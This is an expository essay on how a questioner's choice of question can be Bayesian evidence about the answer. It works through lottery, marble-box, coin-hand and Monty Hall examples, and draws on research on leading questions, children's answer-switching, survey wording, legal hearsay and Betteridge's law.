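# Is being asked a question evidence about the answer? Reasoning about questioners who choose what to ask

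## How a question can be evidence about its answer

People often choose which questions to ask based on something they know, so the fact that this person asked this question now can be evidence about the answer. How strong that evidence is, and whether it favours yes or no, depends on how the questioner chooses her questions. Working this out takes ordinary probability theory, plus a little game theory when the questioner has a stake in the reply.

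A lottery gives a simple case. Alice holds one of a million tickets, exactly one of which wins, and she asks her friend Bob how likely it is that she won. Bob's first thought is "one in a million". Then he wonders why she asks. Most people with a losing ticket never bring it up, whereas someone who has just checked her numbers might well do so, with a grin. (The case comes from an online discussion of oracles, systems that answer questions by reporting probabilities, where the trouble was how to get Bob's first answer instead of his second.)

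### The odds rule

Bob has two events to keep apart. One is E, that Alice won. The other is A, that Alice asked him about E. One in a million is his prior, the probability of E before he takes A into account. Once she has spoken he wants the posterior, P(E | A), the probability of E given A. By the definition of conditional probability, P(E | A) equals P(E) × P(A | E) / P(A), and P(not E | A) equals P(not E) × P(A | not E) / P(A). Dividing the one by the other gets rid of P(A):

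P(E | A) / P(not E | A) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(A | E) / P(A | not E)]

The posterior odds that Alice won equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Here, the likelihood ratio is the probability that she asks given that she won, divided by the probability that she asks given that she lost.

Suppose a winner would ask Bob with probability 0.5 and a loser with probability 0.001, so a winner is 500 times as likely to ask. The prior odds that Alice won are 1 to 999,999, so her question raises them to 500 to 999,999, and the probability rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 2,000. Counting people gives the same result. If each of the million ticket-holders had someone to ask in this way, about a thousand losers would ask, compared with half a winner on average. Bob should therefore still be confident that Alice lost. Her question would bring him to even odds if only one in two million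 losers asked.

If shyness made someone ten times less likely to ask the question whichever answer were true, asking it would still be equally strong evidence, because only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, an online tutorial, illustrates this with two coloured streams running down a waterfall. If the share of each stream that reaches the bottom is halved, the mixture there keeps the same proportions.

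The ratio can also fall below one. A winner who dreads requests for loans might ask with probability only 0.0001. Then the ratio is 0.1, and Alice's question lowers her chance of having won to 1 in 10 million. Silence is evidence too. On the original figures, if Alice never mentions the lottery, her chance falls to about 1 in 2 million, half the prior. The two posteriors, weighted by how often each comes up, average out to the prior, so Bob can't expect in advance that learning whether she asks will, on average, raise or lower his estimate.

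Bob therefore needs to know Alice's selection rule, which is the probability that she asks each possible question, or none, in each state of the world. *Updating Probabilities*, a paper on the same problem with announcements, uses "protocol" for what a speaker would have said in all circumstances. Bob rarely knows the whole rule, but for the lottery he needs only two of its probabilities.

Search engines provide a real version of the lottery. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) looked for people who had typed things like "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer" into Bing, then examined their earlier searches about symptoms. A classifier trained on those earlier searches identified 5 to 15 percent of the eventual cases and wrongly flagged between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the other people. The pattern of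 questions was therefore evidence about the person asking, with a likelihood ratio in the thousands.

The likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds, so the result depends on both. In *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?* (2017), the psychologist Gigerenzer considered 100,000 users, 10 of whom have the disease, and a warning system that detects 10 percent of cases and gives a false alarm to 1 in 10,000 healthy users. The ratio is 1,000, but 10 of the 11 users who get a warning are healthy. Paparrizos and colleagues did better at their strictest setting, with 52 correct alerts to 30 false ones, but their ratio was nearly 5,000, and about 1 in 2,800 of their sample were cases, compared with 1 in 10,000 of Gigerenzer's users.

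They also had no medical records and inferred every diagnosis from later searches. In *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) instead studied patients whom family doctors had referred to a London hospital with suspected cancer, so they could compare search histories with actual diagnoses.

### A questioner who knows nothing

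When P(A | E) equals P(A | not E), the ratio is one and Bob can forget that Alice asked. Selection of this kind is ignorable: given what Bob already knows, she is equally likely to ask whatever the answer is. The clause about what he already knows does real work. Suppose a nurse asks every patient over sixty, and nobody else, about chest pain. To someone listening behind a curtain, her question is evidence that the patient is old, and so that his heart may be bad. To someone who has read his date of birth it is evidence of nothing further. (The matching condition for reports has the name coarsening at random, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) traces the errors that arise without it to a sample space too small to include the selection.)

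The central result about questioners is that if the questioner knows nothing relevant to E beyond what Bob knows, her choice of question gives him no evidence about E, however hostile she is.

To prove it, write K for what Bob knows and S for everything that enters into her choice: what she has seen, what she wants, any coin she tosses. Her choice depends on the world only through S and K. That she knows nothing relevant means that, given K, each possible value s of S is equally likely whether E is true or false. Then, summing over all values of s,

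P(A | E, K) = Σ P(A | s, K) × P(s | E, K) = Σ P(A | s, K) × P(s | not E, K) = P(A | not E, K)

and the likelihood ratio is one. Her hostility sits entirely in the terms P(A | s, K). It may make her ask some questions a thousand times as often as others, but those terms are the same in both sums. They can make a difference to Bob's belief only if s itself varies with E, which is to say, only if hostility comes joined to information.

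"Relevant" information here includes more than the answer itself. When the people in the Bing logs searched for back pain and indigestion, their symptoms were relevant even though they weren't reporting a diagnosis. Likewise, a quizmaster who doesn't know the answer to her own question, but has watched nine contestants in ten get it wrong, knows something relevant that the tenth contestant may not.

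An enemy who knows only what Bob knows can still worsen his score by choosing what to ask. Suppose Bob must state a probability and receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between it and the truth, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If his honest probability is p, his expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. The enemy will therefore ask him about a coin toss and never about something he is nearly sure of. He should expect a larger penalty when she chooses the questions, but he should still answer 0.5, because her choice is not evidence about how the coin landed.

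### Four questioners and ten boxes

Somebody rolled a ten-sided die for each of ten numbered boxes and put a marble in the box if the die showed 1, 2 or 3. Each box therefore holds a marble with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A questioner points to box 4 and asks Bob whether there is a marble in it, and Bob has to say yes or no.

One kind of questioner draws the number of the box from a hat. Another hasn't looked in any of the boxes and asks about box 4 because it is the only red one, so she would ask about it whatever it contained. A helpful questioner has looked in all ten and wants Bob to be right. She expects him to say no, since most boxes are empty, so she asks about an empty box, picking at random if there are several. She asks about a box with a marble only when all ten hold marbles. An adversarial questioner has also looked in all ten, but she gains when Bob answers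 wrongly. She expects a no as well, so she asks about a box with a marble if there is one, picking at random if there are several.

| Questioner | P(asks about box 4) if it holds a marble | P(asks about box 4) if it is empty | Likelihood ratio | Bob's probability of a marble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ignorant and curious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Informed and helpful | 0.000002 | 0.143 | 0.000014 | 0.000006 |
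| Informed and adversarial | 0.324 | 0.004 | 80 | 0.97 |

Bob hears the same words from each questioner, but the right probability ranges from almost zero to almost one. A questioner's goodwill doesn't always move it in the same direction. If the helpful questioner wanted Bob to find marbles and didn't care whether he guessed right, she would point to a full box, and her row would match the adversary's. An ignorant questioner who wished Bob ill would leave his probability at 0.3, by the result just proved.

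The adversary's row holds only while she expects Bob to say no. If she expects him to work out the 0.97 and say yes, she will point to an empty box. If Bob wins a dollar from her when he is right and pays her a dollar when he is wrong, they are playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. With the same stakes against either uninformed questioner, Bob says no, is right 70 percent of the time and makes 40 cents a round on average. If he keeps saying no to an informed adversary, he wins only when all ten boxes are empty, which happens in 2.8 percent of rounds, and he loses about 94 cents a round on average. If he always says yes and she knows it, he loses nearly every time.

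The solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only his own. In this equilibrium, Bob tosses a fair coin to choose his answer, and the adversary looks for a marble in about 51.5 percent of rounds and for an empty box in the rest. The box she points to is then full exactly half the time, so Bob's probability that it is full, on hearing the question, is 0.5. Both players break even, and her look inside the boxes has cost Bob 40 cents a round.

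### The objection that a question asserts nothing

Calling a question evidence may seem odd. Alice didn't claim that she had won, or say anything else that could be true or false, so Bob has no claim to believe or doubt.

All of that is right except the conclusion. Bob's evidence is the event A, that Alice asked, and an event can be evidence without asserting anything. In *All Update is Goat Update*, Egan and Sundell (2024) borrow an example from Robert Stalnaker in which a goat walks into a room. Everyone present learns that a goat has walked in, and perhaps also that there is a careless goatherd nearby. Egan and Sundell argue that people learn from all speech in this way, including statements. The hearer notices that somebody made an utterance with certain features, and infers what follows from that and what he already believes. Critics object that questions mainly do something else, such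 as change the state of the conversation, and Egan and Sundell reply that those effects follow a change in belief. Bob doesn't need to settle this dispute to use his evidence, because he heard Alice ask the question either way.

English courts can treat a question as evidence of a fact it doesn't state. In *Kearley* (1992), callers had rung a man's home asking for drugs. A majority of the House of Lords held that the calls were "implied assertions" that he was a dealer, and therefore hearsay, which courts admit only in limited circumstances. Parliament, which seems to have thought this was a mistake, changed the rule in a 2003 Act, and the Court of Appeal applied the new rule to text messages in *Twist & Ors v R* (2011). The judges reasoned that a message asking whether someone will have any crack tomorrow contains no statement but can be evidence that he deals. They compared it to a chain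 store's buyer phoning a manufacturer to order breakfast cereal. The buyer isn't telling anyone that the firm makes cereal, since both parties know it, but his call is evidence that it does.

The legal reason for trusting such calls also concerns selection rules. Someone who doesn't intend anybody to infer a fact can't be trying to mislead anybody about it. Whether the man texts to ask for crack depends on whether he thinks he will get some, and hardly at all on what a jury might later conclude. The Court of Appeal was cautious about the strength of a single message, which may have gone to a wrong number or rest on a mistake, and noted that several sent independently are stronger evidence. The likelihood ratios of independent messages multiply, so three messages with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000.

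The Ninth Circuit's *6.7 What is Not Evidence*, a model jury instruction for federal trials, lists lawyers' questions among the things jurors may not consider in deciding the facts, because lawyers are not witnesses. This rule governs what may support a verdict, so a juror who thinks a prosecutor wouldn't ask about a hidden knife without some reason may be right about the odds but is still forbidden to draw that inference.

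People do treat a question as evidence about its answer when left to themselves. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, played students recordings of an interviewer who asked a woman either questions that presumed she was outgoing ("What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?") or questions that presumed she was shy. Some students heard only the questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated her extroversion at 5.05 after the first set and 3.74 after the second. When the experimenters said that the interviewer had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl, the ratings were 4.10 and 4.12, which fits the odds rule's requirement that a random questioner's choice make no difference.

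The students who heard nothing about a fishbowl were wrong, because the same woman had answered both sets of questions and the experimenters had chosen them. The students' rule is sensible when an interviewer chooses the questions, but this interviewer hadn't. Swann and colleagues propose that the students assumed she knew something about the woman. That is less clear, because 59 of the 99 people in those conditions said afterwards that the interviewer had known nothing about her.

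In *Is that your final answer?* (2012), Gonzalez, Shafto and colleagues varied what the questioner knew. A preschooler guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and the experimenter asked, "Is that your final guess?" With some children she had first looked under the cups, and with others she had announced that she wouldn't look. If she hasn't looked, the child can ignore her question. If she has, what the question implies depends on what else she could have said. Suppose she says "right" after 90 percent of correct guesses and "wrong" after only half of incorrect ones, and otherwise asks her question. She then asks it after 10 percent of correct guesses and 50 percent of incorrect ones. The question is five times as likely after an incorrect guess, so the child should switch. If she instead says "wrong" more readily than "right", the same question is a reason to stay.

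The 32 children switched on 58 percent of trials when the questioner had looked and on 33 percent when she hadn't. The significance test (p = .01) treats all 96 trials as independent, although each child contributed three, so the result is somewhat weaker than it appears. Switching a third of the time when she hadn't looked was not a mistake, because the two cups were equally likely and switching didn't lower a child's chance of being right. The odds rule applies to the extra switching when she had looked, and the direction of that difference suggests that the children thought she would rather not tell a child that he is wrong.

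## Inferring what the questioner knows and wants

A child who hears "Is that your final guess?" has two things to work out: which cup holds the sticker, and what sort of person is asking. Bob is usually in the same position. He doesn't know the answer, and he doesn't know the questioner's selection rule either, because it depends on what she knows and what she wants. A combination of those two is a questioner type. Bob can treat her type as a second unknown and infer it together with the answer:

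P(E | asked) = Σ P(E | asked, type) × P(type | asked)

For each type, he works out what he would believe if he were sure she was of that type. Then he averages these beliefs, weighting each by the probability that she is of that type given that she asked. That probability is proportional to the type's prior probability times the probability that someone of that type would ask. Using the priors as weights is an easy mistake, and it gives the wrong answer whenever some types ask more often than others.

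### Helpers and tricksters

Suppose a stranger asks Bob whether E is true, and his prior for E is 0.3. She may be asking at random, with probability 0.1 whether or not E is true. She may be a helper, who likes to hint at the truth and asks with probability 0.5 if E is true and 0.1 if it is false. Or she may be a trickster, who wants Bob to mistake her question for a hint and asks with probability 0.1 if E is true and 0.5 if it is false.

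| Type | Prior | P(asks) if E is true | P(asks) if E is false | P(asks) overall | Probability of type once she has asked | P(E) if Bob knew the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random asker | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Helper | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Trickster | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Averaging the last column with the weights beside it gives 0.3, the same as Bob's prior for E. But his probability that the stranger is a trickster has risen from 0.2 to 0.42, because E was probably false to begin with and tricksters ask about false claims. If his prior for E had been 0.7, the same question would instead have raised his probability that the stranger is a helper to 0.42.

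If Bob had been certain that she was asking at random, his probability for E would also be 0.3, and nothing he learned later about her motives would change it. Here, it rises to 0.68 if he finds out that she is a helper and drops to 0.08 if he finds out that she is a trickster. Her type and the answer were independent before she asked, but now learning the answer also tells him about her type. If E is true, she is a helper with probability 0.56, and if E is false, she is a trickster with probability 0.56.

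One question can't settle both. Out of 1,000 such strangers, about 180 would ask, including 70 tricksters asking about something false and 30 helpers asking about something true. Bob hears the same words from all of them, so he needs some other clue to tell them apart. Knowing the stranger's type would raise his accuracy at guessing yes or no from 70 percent to 79 percent.

Her stakes are one clue. Suppose Bob learns that she couldn't gain anything from his mistake, and so rules out the trickster. The random asker and the helper then have priors of 0.75 and 0.25, and her question raises E to 0.46. Her track record is another. Suppose that she has asked him about two other claims, each with a prior of 0.3, and both turned out to be true. She is then a helper with probability 0.86 before she opens her mouth again, and her next question raises E to 0.63. (A patient trickster might ask two honest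 questions first, for exactly this reason.)

Shafto, Eaves, Navarro and Perfors built a model of this kind in *Epistemic trust*, a 2012 paper about how children decide which informants to believe. Their informants make statements instead of asking questions, but the inference is the same. The learner has to judge how knowledgeable and helpful an informant is while also learning about the subject itself. The model reproduces several habits of young children, such as trusting people who have been accurate and distrusting people who mean harm. It explains the differences between three-year-olds and four-year-olds by a change in their default assumptions about informants.

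Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, examined 166 transcripts of mothers talking with young children at home. They could check the accuracy of 84 answers that mothers responded to, and 20 of these were wrong. Mothers responded with a neutral query, such as repeating the question, to 8 percent of the right answers and 35 percent of the wrong ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, so a neutral query raises the probability that the child's answer was wrong from 24 percent to 58 percent. These figures rest on only a dozen neutral queries, and mothers did not respond to most answers.

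In one experiment by the same researchers, 22 children in each group first watched the experimenter tell an adult "That's correct!" when he was right and ask "Is that your final guess?" when he was wrong. The children then played the sticker game and were asked the same question. Fourteen switched their guess if the experimenter had looked under the cups, and seven did if she hadn't. In a second experiment, without the demonstration, 12 of 18 switched compared with 6 of 18. The significance tests were one-sided and each result is weak alone, but the combined result, 26 of 40 against 13 of 40, is fairly solid. The demonstration doesn't seem to have mattered much, presumably because the children already expected adults to avoid saying "wrong". A better test of its effect would add an experimenter who readily says "wrong" and rarely gives praise. Her neutral question ought to make children keep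 their original guess.

### What she is trying to find out

Most people ask questions because they want to know something, not to help or trick anybody, and often what they want to know isn't quite what they asked. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Clark had researchers phone liquor merchants and ask, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Merchants tended to say just yes or no if the caller had begun with "I've got $5 to spend", but more often gave the price if the caller had begun with "I want to buy some bourbon".

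Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, in *Why do you ask?* (2015), turned this into a model. A questioner has a private goal g, which is some feature of the world she wants to learn about. She tends to choose the question q whose likely answers would give her the most information about g, minus the cost of asking. The answerer then reasons backwards:

P(g | q) ∝ P(q | g) × P(g)

This applies the odds rule to goals instead of answers. He then picks the reply most informative about her probable goal. In the whiskey case, the model gives the exact price with probability 0.18 after the bourbon opening and 0.11 after the $5 opening. The difference is in the right direction but not large.

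They also tested the model with a game. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were behind four gates. One player had to find a particular animal, and the other knew where all of them were and could open one gate for her. She could ask one of four questions: "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?". Either dog would be an honest answer to "dog?", but players who heard it strongly preferred to reveal the poodle, because someone who wanted the dalmatian would have asked for it by name. In the same way, they revealed the cat for "pet?" and the whale for "animal?".

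The answerer in this game already knows where the animals are, so what the questioner asks is evidence only about her goal. It is strong evidence because he also knows which other questions she could have asked. If "poodle?" had been one of them, asking "dog?" would have suggested that she didn't mind which dog she found.

The experiment recruited 125 people and excluded 11 who found the instructions confusing. A model that infers the questioner's goals had a correlation of 0.95 with participants' answers, compared with 0.80 for a model that takes the question at face value. This result was partly due to the instructions, which told players to bear the questioner's limited options in mind. In an earlier pilot that put less emphasis on such points, there seemed to be a mixture of players who took the question at face value and players who inferred the questioner's goals.

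In a harder follow-up with 50 new people, ten of whom the researchers excluded, the questioner wanted either the dalmatian or the poodle but could ask only "dalmatian?" or "cat?". To find the poodle, she should ask about the cat and trust the answerer to reason that she would have asked about the dalmatian if she wanted it. People leaned toward this choice overall (p = 0.058), but had no preference on their first trial. They seem to find it easier to infer a goal from someone else's question than to choose a question that relies on someone else inferring theirs.

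The group later studied ordinary requests instead of games. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) asked 162 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay when a customer asks for iced tea. The most common type of reply offered only the iced coffee.

A second experiment, with 130 people, kept the question and the available options fixed but changed the questioner's purpose. In one scenario, which appears in Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins's *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, somebody asks for a blanket, and you have a sleeping bag, a pillow, some bubble wrap and a carpet. You should offer the sleeping bag if she is having friends to sleep over, but the bubble wrap if she is packing a large mirror. People's offers shifted with the purpose. Only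 3 percent of their replies listed everything and 8 percent offered no alternative. A later version of GPT-3, a language model introduced in 2020, listed everything in 42 percent of its replies when it had no example to follow.

*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest version of the model, in which the answerer infers what practical problem the questioner faces and chooses the reply that would help her most with it. A customer who asks for iced tea probably wants iced tea, since someone who wanted iced coffee would have asked for it, so if there is none, the barman should look for the nearest substitute. According to Linglib, an online library of linguistic models, the best fit gave usefulness to the questioner a weight of 0.96 in the iced-tea study and 0.29 in the study that varied the questioner's purpose, with the remaining weight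 on informativeness. Because the model needed such different weights for two similar tasks, it may predict a third poorly even if it describes both of them well.

Models like this also need a list of possible goals, and the list can leave out the right one. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) addresses this problem and reports a study in which 35 people named three goals a questioner might have. They named social goals, such as getting something for a friend, more readily than language models did.

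In police interviews, some interviewers deliberately hide what they are after so that a source doesn't notice what he is giving away. In *How Interviewees Determine What Interviewers Want to Know*, Neequaye, Lorson and Barnett (2026) had 610 people play informants on a drug gang, some cooperative and some resistant. After each question, the participants wrote down what they thought the interviewer wanted to know. When a question was specific, they inferred that the interviewer wanted specific details, whether they were playing a cooperative or a resistant informant. This makes sense, since someone who plans to withhold the important fact must first work out which fact it is. Worryingly, participants were about as confident in their reading after a vague question as after a precise one.

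### Trick and double trick

A questioner who wants Bob to answer wrongly will consider what he will infer from the question. Suppose Carol hides a coin in one hand, holds out both fists and asks Bob, "Is it in my left?" She wins a dollar from him if he guesses wrong and pays him a dollar if he guesses right.

If Carol expects Bob to take her question as a hint, she will trick him by asking about the empty hand. If Bob expects the trick, he will say that the coin is in her right hand. If Carol expects that, she will play a double trick and ask about the hand that holds the coin. And if Bob expects the double trick, he should take the question as a hint after all. Each further step reverses his conclusion, and the reasoning has no natural stopping point.

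The regress is harmless when both people want the same thing. In the game with the animals, a questioner who expects the answerer to read "dog?" as "poodle" has more reason to ask "dog?" when she wants the poodle. Further steps of reasoning support the same reading. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, a 2024 paper about learning systems that question people, describes similar levels of reasoning. At one level, a person judges whether a question is literal or rhetorical by comparing how likely someone would be to ask it to get information and how likely someone would be to ask it to convey information. A question with an obvious answer is a poor way of getting information, so it is probably rhetorical. At the next level, the questioner deliberately asks a question with an obvious answer so that the person will infer what it is meant to convey.

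Bob can end the regress with Carol by recognising that people stop reasoning after some number of steps. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), the economists Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits people's behaviour in many experimental games. Bob can therefore treat Carol's depth of reasoning as part of her type. Suppose he thinks that 60 percent of people in her place would try the trick, 30 percent would try the double trick, and 10 percent would name a hand at random. The coin is then in her left hand with probability 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. He should say it's in her right hand, which earns him an average of 30 cents a round if his percentages are correct.

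The other way is to look for an equilibrium. Carol names the full hand half the time and the empty hand half the time, unpredictably. Her question then has a likelihood ratio of one, and Bob tosses a coin to choose his answer. Neither of them can gain by thinking one step further, so the regress has nothing to feed on. (A question from an adversary in equilibrium needn't always leave the prior alone. In the game with ten boxes, it moved Bob from 0.3 to 0.5.)

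If Bob tosses a coin, he breaks even whatever Carol does, but he gives up the 30 cents he could have made from an ordinary opponent. If he relies on his percentages instead, and Carol has seen them, she will ask about the full hand and take a dollar from him every round. So the estimate of depth works better against a stranger who is playing once and doesn't know how Bob thinks. If Carol has played many times, or can study how Bob answers, the guarantee of breaking even should matter much more to him.

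Bob also has some reason to barely change his mind if he can't decide between the trick and the double trick. If he thinks them equally likely, their effects cancel and he stays at 0.5. The same cancellation left E at 0.3 in the table above, and it doesn't require Bob to believe that Carol is playing an equilibrium.

### Leading questions

Questioners also choose how to word a question, so the wording can be evidence too. In *Eyewitness testimony* (1975), Loftus and Zanni reported showing 100 students a short film of a car accident and then giving them a questionnaire. Some questions had the form "Did you see a broken headlight?" and others "Did you see the broken headlight?" When the item asked about was not in the film, 15 percent of those who read "the" said they had seen it, compared with 7 percent of those who read "a".

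A cooperative speaker says "the broken headlight" only if she thinks there was one. Even without "the", a question can lean towards yes. Roelofsen and colleagues proposed that, other things being equal, cooperative speakers word a yes-or-no question so that the listener is unlikely to reject what it suggests. For example, someone who can see rain doesn't ask "Is it sunny?" *Polar questions in Dutch Sign Language (NGT)* applies this principle to signed questions. In three eye-tracking experiments in English and French, Tian, van Tiel and colleagues (*Representing Polar Questions*, 2021) found that people who heard a positive question attended to both possibilities at first and later favoured the positive one.

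All this depends on the questioner knowing something about the accident. Smith and Ellsworth tested this in *The social psychology of eyewitness accuracy* (1987). Misleading questions about a filmed crime led witnesses to make more errors if they thought the questioner knew about the crime, but not if they thought she knew nothing about it. Repeating a question seems to work similarly. Bonawitz and colleagues describe a study in which four-year-olds changed over a quarter of their answers when an interviewer asked again, and became less accurate. In another study they describe, young children changed fewer answers if the interviewer gave a reason for repeating the question. An innocent reason gives a child less cause to think his first answer was wrong.

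Investigators risk counting the same evidence twice. If an officer suspects that there was a broken headlight, and a witness picks up on this from the officer's question and says yes, the officer may think she has a second source when the answer only repeats her own suspicion.

Survey respondents also draw conclusions from questions and their answer options. In *Self-reports*, a 1999 review, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz describes an experiment in which Germans reported how much television they watched each day. When the scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16 percent chose the top category. When it ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half", 38 percent reported watching more than two and a half hours. Respondents seem to have assumed that the researchers knew roughly how much people watched and had put the typical amount near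 the middle of the scale.

That would usually be a sensible assumption, but here the researchers had chosen the scales to see what would happen. Schwarz also describes an experiment in which people had to explain why a man had committed a mass murder. They wrote more about his personality if the questionnaire's letterhead read "Institute for Personality Research", and more about his circumstances if it read "Institute for Social Research". They had worked out what this questioner wanted to hear about, much as the liquor merchants did. Comparing the two sets of answers is misleading if it treats everyone as having received the same question.

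### Which hypothesis to test

A scientist who runs an experiment is asking a question, and other people can learn something from her choice of question. Suppose a chemist has 10,000 compounds, and one in a thousand would work against malaria. Her test comes out positive for 80 percent of the compounds that work and 1 percent of those that don't. She tests one compound, and the result is positive.

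If she took the compound off the shelf at random, it works with probability 0.07, since the test multiplies odds of 1 to 999 by 80. If she instead chose it because its structure looked promising, and she is 20 times as likely to choose any given compound if it works as if it doesn't, the probability is 0.62. The test result is the same in both cases, and the probabilities differ only because of how she chose the compound.

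Now suppose she tests all 10,000. She gets about 8 correct positives and 100 false ones, so any one of them works with probability 0.07, the same as if she had picked one compound at random and it had tested positive. The extra tests here don't weaken the evidence from any single test, though people often say that a result means less when the researcher has tested many hypotheses. We lose only the evidence that came from her choosing to test that compound in particular.

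This makes it tempting for her to test all of them, report one positive, and claim that she had singled it out from the start. A reader who believes her will overstate the odds by a factor of 20. A public record of her hypothesis from before the experiment shows that she didn't pick it after seeing the result, but she could still have recorded 9,999 others.

Her motives matter as well. If she picks hypotheses because they would make her famous, she may favour surprising ones, which are less likely to be true, so the factor could be below one. A reader who has studied the same compounds and knows everything she knew learns nothing from her choice, because the selection is ignorable for him.

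### Headlines that end in a question mark

In 2009 the technology journalist Ian Betteridge proposed that any headline ending in a question mark can be answered "no". He was annoyed by a TechCrunch story that asked whether the music site Last.fm had given its users' listening data to the record industry. He reasoned that editors state a story as fact when they have the facts to support it, and use a question mark when they suspect the story is wrong but want to run it anyway.

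Counts of headlines have not supported Betteridge's law. In 2015 the data scientist Mats Linander looked at headlines from 26,000 articles on 13 news sites. Of the headlines that were questions, 54 percent could be answered yes or no. The answer was yes for 20 percent of all the question headlines and no for 17 percent, and he couldn't determine it for another 16 percent. Academic titles fit the law even less well. In *Do scholars follow Betteridge's Law?*, from 2016, Cook and Plourde found that yes-or-no titles in a sample of journals were answered yes more often than no. A 2018 count of 2,585 articles in four ecology journals found that 44 percent of the yes-or-no titles led to a yes, 34 percent to a maybe and 22 percent to a no. Scholars may like to present a positive finding as a question, in which case they choose their questions by a different rule from the one Betteridge had in mind.

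These figures refute the law as he stated it, but his reasoning may still be right about newspapers. Suppose an editor has 1,000 stories, of which 800 are true. She puts a question mark on 5 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones, or 40 of each. The answer is yes for half of her question headlines, roughly as in Linander's count. But a reader who sees the question mark should still lower their probability that the story is true from 0.8 to 0.5. To find out whether real editors behave like this, we would have to check how often the same sites' plainly stated headlines turn out to be true.

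## The game-show host who chooses whether to offer a switch

A questioner can choose whether to ask a question at all, and that choice alone can reverse the right answer. The best-known case is the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*. Suppose a contestant, Bob, faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The car is equally likely to be behind any of the doors. Bob picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and asks, "Do you want to switch to door 2?"

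The statistician Steve Selvin posed the problem in 1975. It became famous in 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant told readers of her *Parade* magazine column that the contestant should switch. She estimated that she had received 10,000 letters, most of them from readers who disagreed with her and close to 1,000 from people with PhDs (Tierney, 1991, *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*).

She was right that switching wins with probability 2/3, provided that the rules require the host to open a losing door that Bob didn't pick and then offer him a switch, whether or not his first pick was right.

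### When the host has to make the offer

Bob's first pick is right one time in three. A host who has to follow these rules makes the offer either way, so the offer is not evidence about whether that pick was right. Switching loses if the pick was right and wins if it was wrong, because in that case the host has opened the only other losing door. Switching therefore wins two times in three.

Many of vos Savant's critics argued that two doors were left and so each must have a probability of 1/2. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, wrote to her that seeing a loser raised both remaining doors to 1/2, since neither had any reason to be more likely. But there is a reason. The host was never going to open door 1, because Bob had picked it, whereas she could have opened door 2 if the car hadn't been there. If the car is behind door 1, she opens door 3 with probability 1/2, assuming she chooses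 at random between two losers. If it is behind door 2, she has to open door 3. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of door 2. (Sachs later wrote to vos Savant again to say he was eating humble pie.)

This is easier to see with more doors. In *The Three Doors Problem...-s* (2010), the Leiden statistician Gill recalls that his mother, one of Turing's human computers at Bletchley Park, is the only person he knows who immediately said "switch". She had imagined a hundred doors. If Bob picks one and the host has to open 98 losing doors from the rest, the other door that stays shut has the car 99 times in 100.

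The host might not choose at random between two losing doors. Suppose Bob picks door 1, and the host hates walking, so she opens door 2, the nearer one, whenever she can. If she opens door 3 instead, the car must be behind door 2, and Bob is certain to win if he switches. If she opens door 2, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3. She opens door 2 in two-thirds of rounds and door 3 in the rest, so always switching still wins 2/3 of the time. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, shows that whatever her bias and whichever door she opens, switching wins with probability at least 1/2, so Bob doesn't need to know her habits to know that switching never lowers his chance of winning.

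### When the host can choose

Now suppose the host may decline to make the offer, in which case Bob keeps whatever is behind his door. Let a be the probability that she opens a losing door and offers a switch when his first pick is right, and b the probability that she does so when it is wrong. In 300 rounds, Bob picks the right door about 100 times and gets 100a offers. He picks a wrong door about 200 times and gets 200b offers, and switching wins only in these rounds. So, given that she has made an offer,

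P(switching wins | offer) = 2b / (a + 2b)

The odds rule applies here too. The prior odds that Bob's first pick was wrong are 2 to 1, and her offer multiplies them by b/a. He should switch if b is more than half of a.

| When the host makes the offer | a | b | Rounds with an offer | P(switching wins), given an offer | Rounds Bob wins if he accepts every offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | all | 2/3 | 2/3 |
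| On the toss of a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Always if he is right, half the time if he is wrong | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Only if he is right | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | none |
| Only if he is wrong | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | all |

If Bob refuses every offer, he wins the car a third of the time against any of these hosts. If he accepts every offer, he can win it every time or never, depending on the host, even though he hears the same words and sees the same goat in each case.

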